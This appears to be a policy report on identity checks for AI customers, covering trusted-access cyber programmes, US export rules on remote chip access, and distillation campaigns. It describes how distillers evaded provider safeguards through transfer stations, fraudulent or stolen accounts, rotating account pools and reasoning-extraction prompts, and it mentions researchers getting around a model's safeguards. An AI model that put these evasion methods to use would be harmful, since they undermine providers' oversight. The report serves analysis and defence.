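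For some conditions, Anthropic relies only on the applicant's word. Ana must attest that her firm carries out background checks, uses company-controlled devices and limits outgoing network connections. Anthropic enforces others technically. On its own API platform, for example, it keeps a Red Team workspace inactive until the customer has switched off API keys, the reusable codes that software uses to log in and that thieves can copy.

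Even after approval, Ana cannot immediately use Claude's extra capabilities on a client's network. Anthropic's first approval covers only work on an organisation's own systems and independent research such as bug bounties, in which a company rewards outsiders for reporting flaws. To work for clients, Ana needs a second approval as a "managed service", under which her staff must review everything before the client receives it. OpenAI appears more flexible. It allows Ana to test systems she doesn't own if she has explicit permission, but forbids her to pass the access on to her customers.

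Anthropic also considers who will ultimately benefit from the work. An October version of its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) said that Anthropic takes more care with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, and that it considers whether a government could compel an organisation to hand over its access. These judgments resemble a bank's risk profile more than a passport check does. The resemblance continues after admission, because Anthropic requires most participants to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse. Customers with an exemption for its most capable models may use the programme for internal work without retention.

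| Scheme and date | Who goes through it | Evidence | What access follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI organisation verification, April 2025 | API customers who want certain models or features | Government ID from a supported country, usable for one organisation every 90 days | o3 streaming, reasoning summaries, image model |
| OpenAI organisation verification, October 2026 | Customers whom OpenAI prompts before they use a product, feature, model or programme | Company records, physical ID and possibly a selfie, depending on the product; one account or organisation per person | The item requested, sometimes after a further review |
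| Anthropic identity and business verification, August 2026 | Users of certain capabilities, and accounts that Anthropic selects in routine or safety checks | Physical ID and possibly a selfie; firms add name, address and registration number | Use of the capability concerned |
| Anthropic ownership rule, September 2025 | All companies, wherever they operate | Ownership and control; the announcement gives no method of checking | None for firms under control from unsupported regions |
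| OpenAI Daybreak Blue for individuals, November 2026 | Adult applicants on a paid plan | ID check and physical security key | Fewer refusals on some general models |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red, November 2026 | Organisations that apply | Separate review, stronger verification and access controls | Specialised cyber models and fewer refusals on the newest general models |
| Anthropic Defense Access, December 2026 | Individuals and organisations that apply | Identity or business check, description of work, promised security controls | Fewer blocks on defensive work |
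| Anthropic Red Team Access, December 2026 | Organisations that apply, with up to 75 users | The same, plus proof of experience and stricter controls | Authorised attacks and tools for carrying them out |
| Anthropic Specialized Access, December 2026 | Organisations that apply, with up to 25 users | In-depth review with the US government and proof of authority to test critical systems | Testing of systems such as power grids |

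### When another company stands in between

According to CNAS, a developer may see little or nothing of what customers do when they use its model through a cloud platform. In the trusted access programmes, however, the developer still decides who gets access.

A company that wants to use OpenAI's restricted cyber capabilities through Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for running other companies' models, must apply to OpenAI and get its approval. OpenAI's terms of August 2026 required the customer to report suspected misuse of its login details. The programme's terms did not themselves let OpenAI see the customer's requests on Bedrock, so OpenAI may have known much more about the applicant than about how it later used the capabilities.

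Anthropic has customers who use Claude through a cloud provider connect their cloud account to an Anthropic account. If Ana uses Claude on Google's cloud, she creates an Anthropic account, enters her Google project's identifier and runs a command that proves she administers the project. Then she goes through Anthropic's check. On Google's Agent Platform, she must also turn on data sharing with Anthropic for each model and location she uses, which implies that Anthropic doesn't otherwise receive this data. Anthropic can then connect her identity to her activity, as it can for a direct customer.

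This arrangement depends on the cloud platform. As of early December 2026, Anthropic required human review of automated safety warnings by default, which Bedrock did not yet support. Anthropic therefore limited the programme on Bedrock to organisations with a data retention exemption. It plans to admit others once a new system lets eligible customers keep the data in storage they control. Anthropic could check who most Bedrock customers were, but lacked the monitoring it wanted before giving them the extra capabilities.

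Checks are more complicated when people reach a model through a company that builds on it or resells it. Suppose Ana uses Claude inside another company's coding tool. If the tool's maker supports the programme, it gives her an enrolment link, and she verifies herself with Anthropic and connects her profile on the tool. Anthropic can then identify both her and the tool's maker. A similar link could work for an aggregator that agreed to provide one. OpenAI is stricter and forbids customers to resell Daybreak access or pass it on to outside users.

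These links cover only people who want restricted cyber capabilities. Someone collecting ordinary coding answers through an intermediary has no reason to enrol, so the developer may still know only the intermediary's identity.

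## What do governments require or propose?

OpenAI and Anthropic largely wrote their own rules for checking customers. In the United States, the clearest legal duty to ask about AI customers falls on the companies that supply advanced chips to data centres. This duty comes from an export rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, and it covers rented computing power but not accounts with a model developer. Most of the other American measures are drafts, bills or recommendations. The government briefly restricted access to finished models in June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using two of them. Anthropic couldn't quickly tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone.

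### The 2024 draft rule for cloud providers

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department published a draft rule that resembled Egan and Heim's scheme but applied only to foreign customers. *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024) traces the rule to two executive orders. President Trump signed the first in January 2021, after hackers linked to Russia broke into US government networks, partly by hijacking cloud services that Microsoft managed. The order required Commerce to make cloud companies verify the identity of foreign account holders. The work stalled early in the Biden administration because the industry objected. President Biden revived it in his October 2023 order on AI, Executive Order 14110, which also responded to a concern about who was training large models.

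The draft would have required each cloud provider to run a customer identification programme. The provider would have had to collect a foreign customer's name, address, payment details, telephone number and network address, and take steps to identify the beneficial owners. The draft would also have covered resellers, which buy cloud capacity and sell it on.

Providers would also have had to tell Commerce when they or their resellers learned that a foreign customer was going to train a large model. The report would have covered how much computing power the customer expected to use, when the training would start and finish, what kind of model it was, and the customer's cybersecurity, including any past breach that might let someone steal the finished model. Commerce could then have used "special measures" to make the provider close an account or refuse to open one, for example if the customer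 was a known hacker.

A provider can get some of this from its billing records, but Allison and Triolo expected the provider to rely on the customer for much of the rest, and a customer could leave out whatever it wanted to hide. The reporting duty also would not have covered most distillers, because their fine-tuning jobs would hardly count as training a large model. Foreign distillers would still have had to identify themselves.

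Commerce took comments until 29 April 2024 and planned to issue final rules by the end of that year. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the AI order, which was the basis for the reporting duty, but this did not cancel his own 2021 order, which was the basis for the identification programme. It is unclear whether Commerce then withdrew the draft, finalised part of it or left it pending, so it should not be read as a current duty on cloud companies.

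Both orders relied heavily on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1970s law that lets the president restrict dealings with foreigners in an emergency and underlies most US sanctions. Allison and Triolo warned that applying the law too broadly could provoke a court challenge that weakened the wider sanctions system. Several newer proposals against distillation rely on the same law.

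### Renting chips instead of buying them

US export controls apply to goods, software and technology. If a company in Shenzhen rents time on chips in Malaysia, the chips stay in Malaysia and the company receives only the results of its computation. The Commerce Department had long advised that providing computing power was a service outside its export rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

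In October 2023 Commerce prohibited the export of advanced chips to third countries if they were "for an entity" with headquarters in China or Macau. It did not say whether this covered chips that such a company would only rent. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Chinese companies could not buy the best chips but apparently could rent them elsewhere, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers.

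The U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* would close this gap by adding "remote access" to the activities Commerce may control under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from a different location, if Commerce finds the use could seriously endanger national security or foreign policy. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026 and sent it to the Senate, according to The Lobby News' *Remote Access Security Act*. WilmerHale still called it "proposed" on 18 November. If the Senate does not pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

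The bill lets Commerce require licences but does not require anyone to check a customer's identity. However, a seller that needs a licence to serve foreigners has to find out which customers are foreign. The definition includes access that results from negligence, so a company that never asked could be in violation, although the bill leaves the standard for criminal liability unchanged.

The bill covers remote access to an "item" already subject to export law. A rented chip plainly qualifies. CNAS expects the bill to cover model APIs too, but lawyers dispute whether a finished model qualifies when the customer receives only its answers.

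### The rule of November 2026

Commerce released an interim final rule on remote access to advanced chips on 16 November 2026, without waiting for the Senate to act. The rule became binding when it was published three days later. Commerce may still revise it after the comment period ends on 18 January 2027, according to The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026).

The rule requires a supplier to get a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will provide a large amount of computing power to companies from China, Macau or other places under a US arms embargo. A company is covered if its headquarters or its ultimate parent's headquarters is in one of these places. Data centres that already serve such companies above the rule's limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

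Suppose an American company sells chips to a data centre in Malaysia, which rents them to a firm in Singapore whose parent is in Beijing. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), the supplier must ask whether the data centre's customers include restricted companies, and the data centre is expected to have checked. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that if the data centre will not provide this information, the supplier is presumed to know of a prohibited use. The rule also covers a firm with no Chinese parent that trains models on behalf of a Chinese company.

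This is essentially the beneficial-owner part of a bank's check, and the seller performs it on its customer's customer. A passport would be of little use because the rule depends on where a company and its parent are headquartered.

The limit is 12 million units of "aggregate total processing performance", which combines a chip's speed with the size of the numbers it handles. An Nvidia H100 scores roughly 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 of them. Heim and Egan thought a frontier training run would need 48,000 chips, far more than the limit allows, so such runs should become much harder for a Chinese company to rent. A distiller could rent 512 H100s, enough to finish even a large fine-tuning job within days, and stay under the limit as long as no other restricted company used the same data centre or others linked to it.

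The rule's legal basis is open to dispute. WilmerHale notes that Commerce had argued for the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law to regulate remote access. Commerce now says its 2023 rule already prohibited these rentals, according to the National Law Review. A company that rented chips to Chinese customers in 2024 might therefore have broken a rule that few people at the time thought covered such rentals.

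It is unclear whether the EU, the UK or China imposes comparable duties. The American rule applies worldwide, so a data centre in Frankfurt or London that wants more of the covered chips can still expect questions about its customers. In 2024, Allison and Triolo suggested that AI developers instead report large training runs to their own governments, which would share selected information with one another. Cloud companies would only confirm that a developer had reported. Allison and Triolo thought this would cause less resentment abroad than sending foreign customers' details directly to the US government.

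### Measures aimed at distillation

The White House memorandum of 23 April 2026, known as NSTM-4, accuses foreign entities, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. According to Asia Times, it says they used tens of thousands of proxy accounts to avoid detection. The administration promises to tell AI companies what it knows about the methods and people involved, help the companies coordinate, develop best practices with them, and "explore" ways of holding foreign actors accountable. The memorandum doesn't require AI companies to check anyone. The Next Web points out that it is a non-binding policy statement and came with no sanctions. Government Executive (2026) reported that a presidential memorandum in June directed the defence secretary and the head of the National Security Agency (NSA), among others, to work with companies on protecting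 models from theft and copying.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version of the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, H.R. 8283, on 22 April. According to Just Security, it would give the executive branch 180 days to determine which foreign entities had extracted capabilities from American models and who had supplied them with networks of fraudulent accounts. The executive branch would then publish the names, report to Congress and update its findings every year for three years. A government committee would vote on whether to add each of them to the Entity List. The president could also freeze their property under IEEPA but would not have to, which leaves him room to bargain with companies that agree to stop.

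The bill would set up a voluntary, confidential channel for AI companies to report attacks, and have the government publish advice on detecting them. It would not require the companies to verify their customers. In early June the bill was still a proposal, and Just Security suggested that Congress might add it to the annual defence bill.

Punishing offenders with sanctions creates work for sellers. American firms have to make sure they aren't serving a company on a sanctions list, and Just Security expects cloud providers and API intermediaries to face significant screening costs. Under the Treasury's 50 percent rule, full sanctions also cover any company that sanctioned parties own by half or more, even if it isn't listed itself. Suppose the Treasury sanctions a developer in Beijing that owns half of a firm in Singapore. An AI company that checks only the Singapore firm's name against the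 list would find no match and could still break the law by serving it. OpenAI and Anthropic do not ask for owners' names in their published business checks, so those checks would not reliably prevent this.

According to a CNAS report of 2 June, Commerce does not treat cloud services or API responses as items it controls. Adding a Chinese developer to the Entity List might therefore embarrass it without making it illegal for US companies to sell it model access. CNAS proposes that the president declare an emergency under IEEPA and prohibit US companies from providing AI services to designated foreign companies. Chinese developers would face this ban first, then full sanctions if they continued. Resellers that help them would face full sanctions immediately.

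Sellers would need to check customers' identities to comply with this ban, though it would not prescribe a check either. CNAS also wants to add foreign intermediaries to the Entity List if they lack adequate KYC controls and distillers have used them. This proposal comes closer to requiring checks than anything in NSTM-4 or H.R. 8283, but it would punish intermediaries only after distillers had used them. CNAS recommends that the government give smaller American developers guidance on verifying business customers.

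These measures help little if each seller knows only its own customers. A developer that catches a distiller could warn its competitors, but the Stored Communications Act restricts what companies may disclose about customers and their messages. The act has an exception for protecting the provider's own "rights or property", but lawyers have not settled how far it covers sharing across the industry. CNAS asks the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to clarify that companies may exchange details such as network origins and patterns of use. It also wants the NSA to tell companies who is behind anonymous accounts, since an intelligence agency may be able to identify users when document checks fail.

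| Measure | Status | Identity checks | Consequences for offenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft cloud rule, January 2024 | Draft; fate after January 2025 not established | Cloud providers would identify foreign customers and their beneficial owners | Commerce could have accounts closed |
| Remote Access Security Act (H.R. 2683) | Passed the House in January 2026; still a proposal in mid-November | None directly; sellers that needed a licence would have to know who was foreign | Export penalties would extend to remote access |
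| Commerce rule on remote access to chips | In force since 19 November 2026; open for comment | Chip suppliers ask about data centres' customers and their parent companies | Supplying chips without a required licence breaks export law |
| NSTM-4 | Policy statement of April 2026; not binding | None | A promise to explore measures |
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283) | Passed a House committee in April 2026; still a proposal in early June | None directly; sellers would have to screen for sanctioned companies | Public list, possible Entity List entry, optional sanctions |
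| CNAS's ban on services | Recommendation of June 2026 | None directly; sellers would have to recognise designated companies | Loss of American AI services, then full sanctions |

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Commerce treated API access as a controlled export on 12 June 2026, ten days after CNAS wrote that it did not. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter that day requiring a licence before it gave any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, two versions of one model released on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected organisations that defend computer systems. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). News Times (2026), which carried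 Bloomberg's report, says the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties.

The US Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for certain transactions. The department has regularly sent such letters to companies that export chips to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls this letter's breadth unprecedented because it applied to foreign nationals everywhere.

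The letter did not explain the government's concern in detail. Anthropic later said that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities, in one case with code showing how to exploit the flaw. The company said that less capable models could do the same and that this was routine defensive work.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company suspended both models for all users because it "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". It was already asking some users for identity documents, but asking everyone would not have been enough. The export rules don't count lawful permanent residents as foreign nationals, so a French passport doesn't show whether its holder may use the model. An ordinary American driving licence usually doesn't show citizenship.

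Business accounts would have been even harder to check. Suppose a law firm in Chicago has built Fable into its document software. Anthropic could verify the partner who opened the account and still not know that a Canadian colleague in Toronto was typing the questions. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that such an order may require companies to control every internal tool and automated agent that sends requests to the model. Anthropic would have to rely on the firm to check its own staff.

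The government began restoring access on 26 June, when it sent a second letter allowing "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 without a licence. The exemption included those partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's own, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Access for these users now depended on whether their organisation was on an approved list rather than on their nationality, much as in a trusted access programme.

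On 30 June Commerce lifted the requirement for both models. Fable 5 became available worldwide again the next day, while Mythos 5 remained limited to approved organisations. According to *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026), Commerce cited Anthropic's commitments to look for security risks, report malicious use and work with the government on future releases. Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and says it blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. Anthropic's published commitments do not include checking users' identity or nationality.

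Several reports in mid-June said that the models were back with compulsory identity checks. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Reports of Identity Checks and Nationality Controls on Fable 5 Are Unconfirmed* (2026) could not confirm them, and both models were still suspended on 22 June. PixelMind AI (2026), a small news site, inferred from Anthropic's revised privacy policy that Americans would regain access by proving their citizenship, but that policy took effect on 8 July, a week after Fable had returned to users of every nationality.

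Lawyers still disagree about whether Commerce had the power to do this. Under the export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export to that person's home country, but only if the technology is "released" to them. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that answering a prompt probably isn't a release, since the user never sees the model's parameters, design or source code. Commerce could reply that someone who collects enough answers can use distillation to reproduce some of what the model can do. The essay counters that the rules on releases to foreigners inside the country cover source code, which programmers write and read, but not the object code that a computer runs, even though a determined engineer can work backwards from object code to source code. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation probably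 shouldn't make each answer a release.

The comparison seems fair for an ordinary user, who asks a few questions and could not rebuild anything from the answers. It is less convincing for a customer who collects millions of answers for that purpose, yet the June order treated both the same way. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor whom the essay cites, has suggested that a particular answer might itself be controlled technology if it contained information needed to develop a controlled item. Commerce's letter did not rely on this alternative theory and restricted the models as a whole.

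An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Commerce lifted the order a week later without conceding the point, and reserved the right to reimpose it. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). If Commerce's reading of the law is correct, it can require nationality checks for another model by letter, without waiting for the Remote Access Security Act. Anthropic had less than a day's notice in June. A company given equally short notice would probably have to shut out everyone, as Anthropic did, unless it had already established who its users were.

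## How did the accused companies get access to the models?

The companies accused of distillation mostly used accounts that somebody else had opened. Anthropic bans Chinese-controlled companies, so a developer in Beijing cannot openly sign up for Claude. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Chinese developers generally went through transfer stations, which are resellers that provide model access to customers the provider does not serve. These resellers open thousands of accounts with false identities and fake or stolen payment cards, or use login credentials stolen from genuine customers. Some developers also bought records of other people's conversations with a model, which does not require an account.

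### The campaigns that companies have disclosed

Google and OpenAI described distillation campaigns on 12 February 2026. According to CNAS, Google reported one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts designed to extract reasoning traces, but did not identify who ran it. OpenAI told a House committee about a "maturing ecosystem" of distillers who changed their methods as OpenAI added protections.

Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed over 13 million exchanges with Claude to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in all. Anthropic did not say when the campaigns began or ended. It traced them partly through network addresses and request metadata, the technical information that accompanies each request. The metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot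 staff and led to particular researchers at DeepSeek. The timing of MiniMax's requests matched its public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

These figures come to about 670 exchanges per account, but the average differed widely between companies. Moonshot used only "hundreds" of accounts. If that means 500, its accounts averaged about 6,800 exchanges each, and the other two companies' accounts averaged roughly 560.

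In a June letter seen by Reuters, Anthropic accused Alibaba of the largest distillation campaign it had found (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). Figures of 28.8 million exchanges and about 25,000 accounts have circulated in connection with that accusation, but Anthropic's September report does not repeat them. It instead attributes over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July. A count made in June cannot include July and may start before May, but the two periods probably overlap, so adding the totals could count some exchanges twice.

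The numbers of accounts are even less comparable. The September report's figure of "more than 3,500" fraudulent accounts is for the campaign's peak, when Alibaba sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or about 850 per account. The total must be higher, because one of the two main pools alone contained nearly 5,000 accounts. Dividing all 151 million exchanges by 3,500 therefore gives too high a figure per account, about 43,000. When Anthropic banned the first pool, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second. Some accounts in the second pool had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so even a correct total may include accounts used by more than one company.

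Moonshot and DeepSeek also passed their own customers' requests to Claude, according to Anthropic. Someone who asked Moonshot's Kimi model a question could receive Claude's answer under Kimi's name, and Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges for training. In one ten-day period, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts, an average of fewer than six per account per day. Most of the accounts appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Many of the requests came from people doing ordinary work. One was an engineer at a large Chinese state-owned company, who unknowingly exposed internal code and working login credentials to an American company.

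DeepSeek selected some of the customers who used its models through outside coding tools and relayed their requests to Claude. Anthropic attributes over 12.1 million exchanges in 14 days of July to DeepSeek, about 80 times the company's whole February figure. Xiaomi answered its customers with its own model, then replayed their saved sessions through Claude to produce training data. Most of that traffic began just as a free trial of Xiaomi's model was ending, and Anthropic suspects Xiaomi offered the trial to collect material.

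Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, used far fewer accounts. It rotated through 273 over ten days, while Anthropic counted 770,609 exchanges in Zhipu's pipeline for extracting reasoning, or about 2,800 per account. If the same accounts carried all of the roughly 3 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Zhipu in those days, the average was about 11,000.

OpenAI's disclosure involved far fewer requests. Activity began on 1 July and rose sharply on 24 and 25 July, when over 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests that matched a pattern for extracting hidden reasoning, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. OpenAI had stopped the campaign by 28 July. It did not say how many attempts succeeded, and was unsure whether one group was behind them all. OpenAI's wider count was more than 15,000 users with related activity, according to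 IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. OpenAI attributed a core group of these users to people linked to Moonshot.

| Disclosure | Accused company | Period | Exchanges | Accounts | Exchanges per account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, February 2026 | Not named | Not given | Over 100,000 prompts | Not given | Unknown |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax | Not given | Over 16 million | About 24,000 | About 670 |
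| Anthropic, June 2026 | Alibaba | Not established | 28.8 million | About 25,000 | About 1,150 |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | No total; over 3,500 at the peak | About 850 a day at the peak |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Moonshot, all activity | May to July | Over 23 million | Not given | Unknown |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Moonshot, relayed requests | Ten days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 56 |
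| Anthropic, September 2026 | DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Not given | Unknown |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Zhipu, extraction pipeline | Ten days in June | 770,609 | 273 | About 2,800 |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | About 270 |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Partly people linked to Moonshot | 24 and 25 July | 16,000 requests | Over 4,000 users | About 4 |

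Anthropic and OpenAI count different things in these rows. Anthropic counts exchanges that it attributes to a company, including relayed ones that the company may never have used for training. OpenAI counts only requests that matched the extraction pattern, so the same users may have sent many others.

Even so, the averages suggest what a per-account limit would catch. If a provider had asked for more proof once an account reached 10,000 exchanges, Moonshot's relay accounts would have stayed well below that limit over ten days. Alibaba's would have reached it after about 12 days at their peak rate, and Zhipu's might have passed it. The companies have published only totals, so a few busy accounts in any of these campaigns could also have exceeded the limit.

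### Who can see the customer

CNAS divides the information that might expose a distiller into four kinds: the customer's identity, the network address the requests come from, the customer's behaviour over time, and the content of the requests and answers. A developer sees all four on its own API, but an intermediary can hide or scatter much of it.

| Route to the model | Customer's identity | Network address | Behaviour | Content |
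|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own API | The developer sees the account details | The developer sees it | The developer sees use of its own service only | The developer sees it |
| Cloud platform | The platform sees the account details; the developer may not | The platform sees it; the developer may not | The platform sees use of its own service; the developer may see nothing | The platform can see it; the developer may not |
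| Aggregator | The aggregator knows its customer; the company running the model may see only the aggregator | The aggregator sees the customer's; the company running the model may see the aggregator's | The aggregator can see the whole pattern; each company running a model sees a part | The aggregator forwards it; each company running a model sees what it answers |
| Self-hosted routing software | No intermediary knows it; the company running the model sees whatever credentials the user presents | The company running the model sees it unless the user hides it | Each company running a model sees a part | Each company running a model sees what it answers |
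| Transfer station | Some stations know the buyer; the company running the model sees someone else's credentials | Some stations know the buyer's; the company running the model sees a relay | The company running the model sees it mixed with other customers' use | The company running the model sees it; so can stations that forward requests |

"Seeing" an identity here means seeing the details the account holder supplied, which may be false. A company also may not use the information it can access. Within a cloud company, security, abuse and sales staff may each have only part of the information about a customer.

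Developers have the strongest reason to look for distillation, because a successful distiller becomes their competitor. Cloud platforms have less reason, because they also host open-weight models from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, and a more capable Chinese model can become another product for them to sell. Aggregators earn money by processing requests and, according to CNAS, have no formal relationship with the developers that would push them to investigate. OpenRouter has a setting that sends requests only to models whose developers permit distillation, but customers choose whether to turn it on.

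A willing aggregator could still be very useful, because it can connect an account on its own service with requests that reach several developers. CNAS therefore wants American aggregators to join an industry forum for sharing warning signs. Self-hosted routing software also spreads requests over several services, but it is free to copy and customers run it on their own computers. That leaves no company in the middle that could connect the requests or on which a government could impose a KYC duty.

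Transfer stations have a commercial reason to hide their customers. CNAS found that they were concentrated in Hong Kong and Singapore, and that the top reseller of Claude access had made more than 50,000 transactions. One relay company claims Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent as clients and lists a "ban cost" among its ordinary expenses, so it apparently expects to lose accounts and includes the loss in its prices. Anthropic says another network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Many people buy from transfer stations because they want help with code or translation, and their requests make the distiller's harder to pick out.

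However, a transfer station cannot hide the prompts from the provider, because the model has to process them. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully. Such a request is unremarkable on its own, but it stands out when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations. A provider can sometimes detect that pattern without knowing who holds the accounts. To do more than close them, it has to connect the pattern to a company.

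Anthropic uses identity checks against these networks. In February it said it had strengthened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. By September it could also require identification when its systems detected signs of resale or of use from unsupported countries such as China, Russia and Iran. These triggers are more specific than the ones on its help page. Anthropic bans accounts that fail the checks.

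Legal action against the resellers is possible but slow. In December 2024 Microsoft sued people behind a service that resold stolen access to OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud. The named defendants were in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and the United Kingdom, so a single case may involve police and courts in several places.

### Conversation records bought from others

According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought records of Claude conversations from data vendors and trained on them. The records came from other companies' applications or routing services, which saved their users' conversations with Claude and sold them. Some transfer stations, which charge customers for access to Claude, also sell those conversations to AI developers, often without the customers' knowledge.

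Checking an account holder's identity doesn't screen people who buy records of the account's conversations with a model. Suppose a software company in Berlin passes every identity check and gives its staff access to Claude through a coding application. If the application's maker sells the staff's conversations, each account still has a genuine owner, a normal volume of use and an honest purpose, and the buyer never sends Claude a request. To prevent the sale, Anthropic would have to learn what the application's maker does with its records, perhaps through contracts and audits.

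A developer that buys records of other people's conversations also has less control over what they cover. With its own access, it could ask a million questions about the particular skill it wants to improve. But the purchased conversations contain real users' problems, and a developer might struggle to invent equally varied ones.

Anthropic says MiniMax set up a reselling service through a shell company with no obvious links to it. The service offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own. Anthropic infers that MiniMax built it to collect customers' conversations for training. The inference is reasonable, since a reseller would normally have reason to offer its parent company's models too, but Anthropic did not say that it had seen MiniMax train on these records. It also gave no number of exchanges for either SenseTime or MiniMax in September, so the size of this trade is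 unknown.

CNAS describes another route that needs no account with the original provider. Once one Chinese developer has trained a model on an American model's answers, other developers can distil from that Chinese model. If it is open-weight, they can download it and collect as many answers as their own chips can produce.

### The American government's advisory

On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls it the government's most detailed public account so far. According to the agencies, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had taken billions of tokens from versions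 of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The agencies consider distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and believe the Chinese government likely knows about it.

They describe much the same routes as CNAS: model developers' own APIs, cloud platforms, aggregators and transfer stations. They add that Chinese companies buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers to save money. If one route stops working, automated systems move the requests to another.

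In the advisory, the agencies also claim that Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on data from GPT-4o and Kimi K3 on "significant" data from Anthropic's Fable, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* reports that the agencies also dispute DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million, because they think it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data.

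The agencies recommend that providers verify account holders' identities more strictly and more closely monitor individual subscriptions that handle as much work as a whole business. Other warning signs include use around the clock, new subscriptions that quickly reach their maximum, and groups of accounts that behave alike. An identity check could connect a subscription to a person, but if a team shares it, only monitoring is likely to reveal the other users.

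The agencies also suggest that providers share information about suspicious activity, limit how much of a model's reasoning they reveal, and send suspected distillers to weaker models without telling them. These measures can work even if the provider never learns the customer's name. With the last measure, an honest customer whom the provider wrongly suspects would get worse answers without knowing why.

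### The denials and the evidence

China's embassy in Washington denied the accusations and said Beijing "attaches great importance to the protection of intellectual property rights", according to TechRadar. In private talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no firm commitments, according to Reuters reporting in The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*.

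Moonshot denied in July that it had created Kimi K3 through distillation. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment about the June letter when Chen and Zhang published their article in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. They quoted Tian Feng, former head of a research institute at SenseTime, who called the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder" from Chinese competitors and pointed out that distillation is common in the industry. Anthropic accused SenseTime less than three months after the article appeared.

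Tian is right about the technique but does not address the complaint, which is mainly about false accounts and broken terms of service. Companies outside China also train on rivals' answers. According to Engadget, OpenAI has noted that Elon Musk admitted in court that xAI had trained models on OpenAI's outputs.

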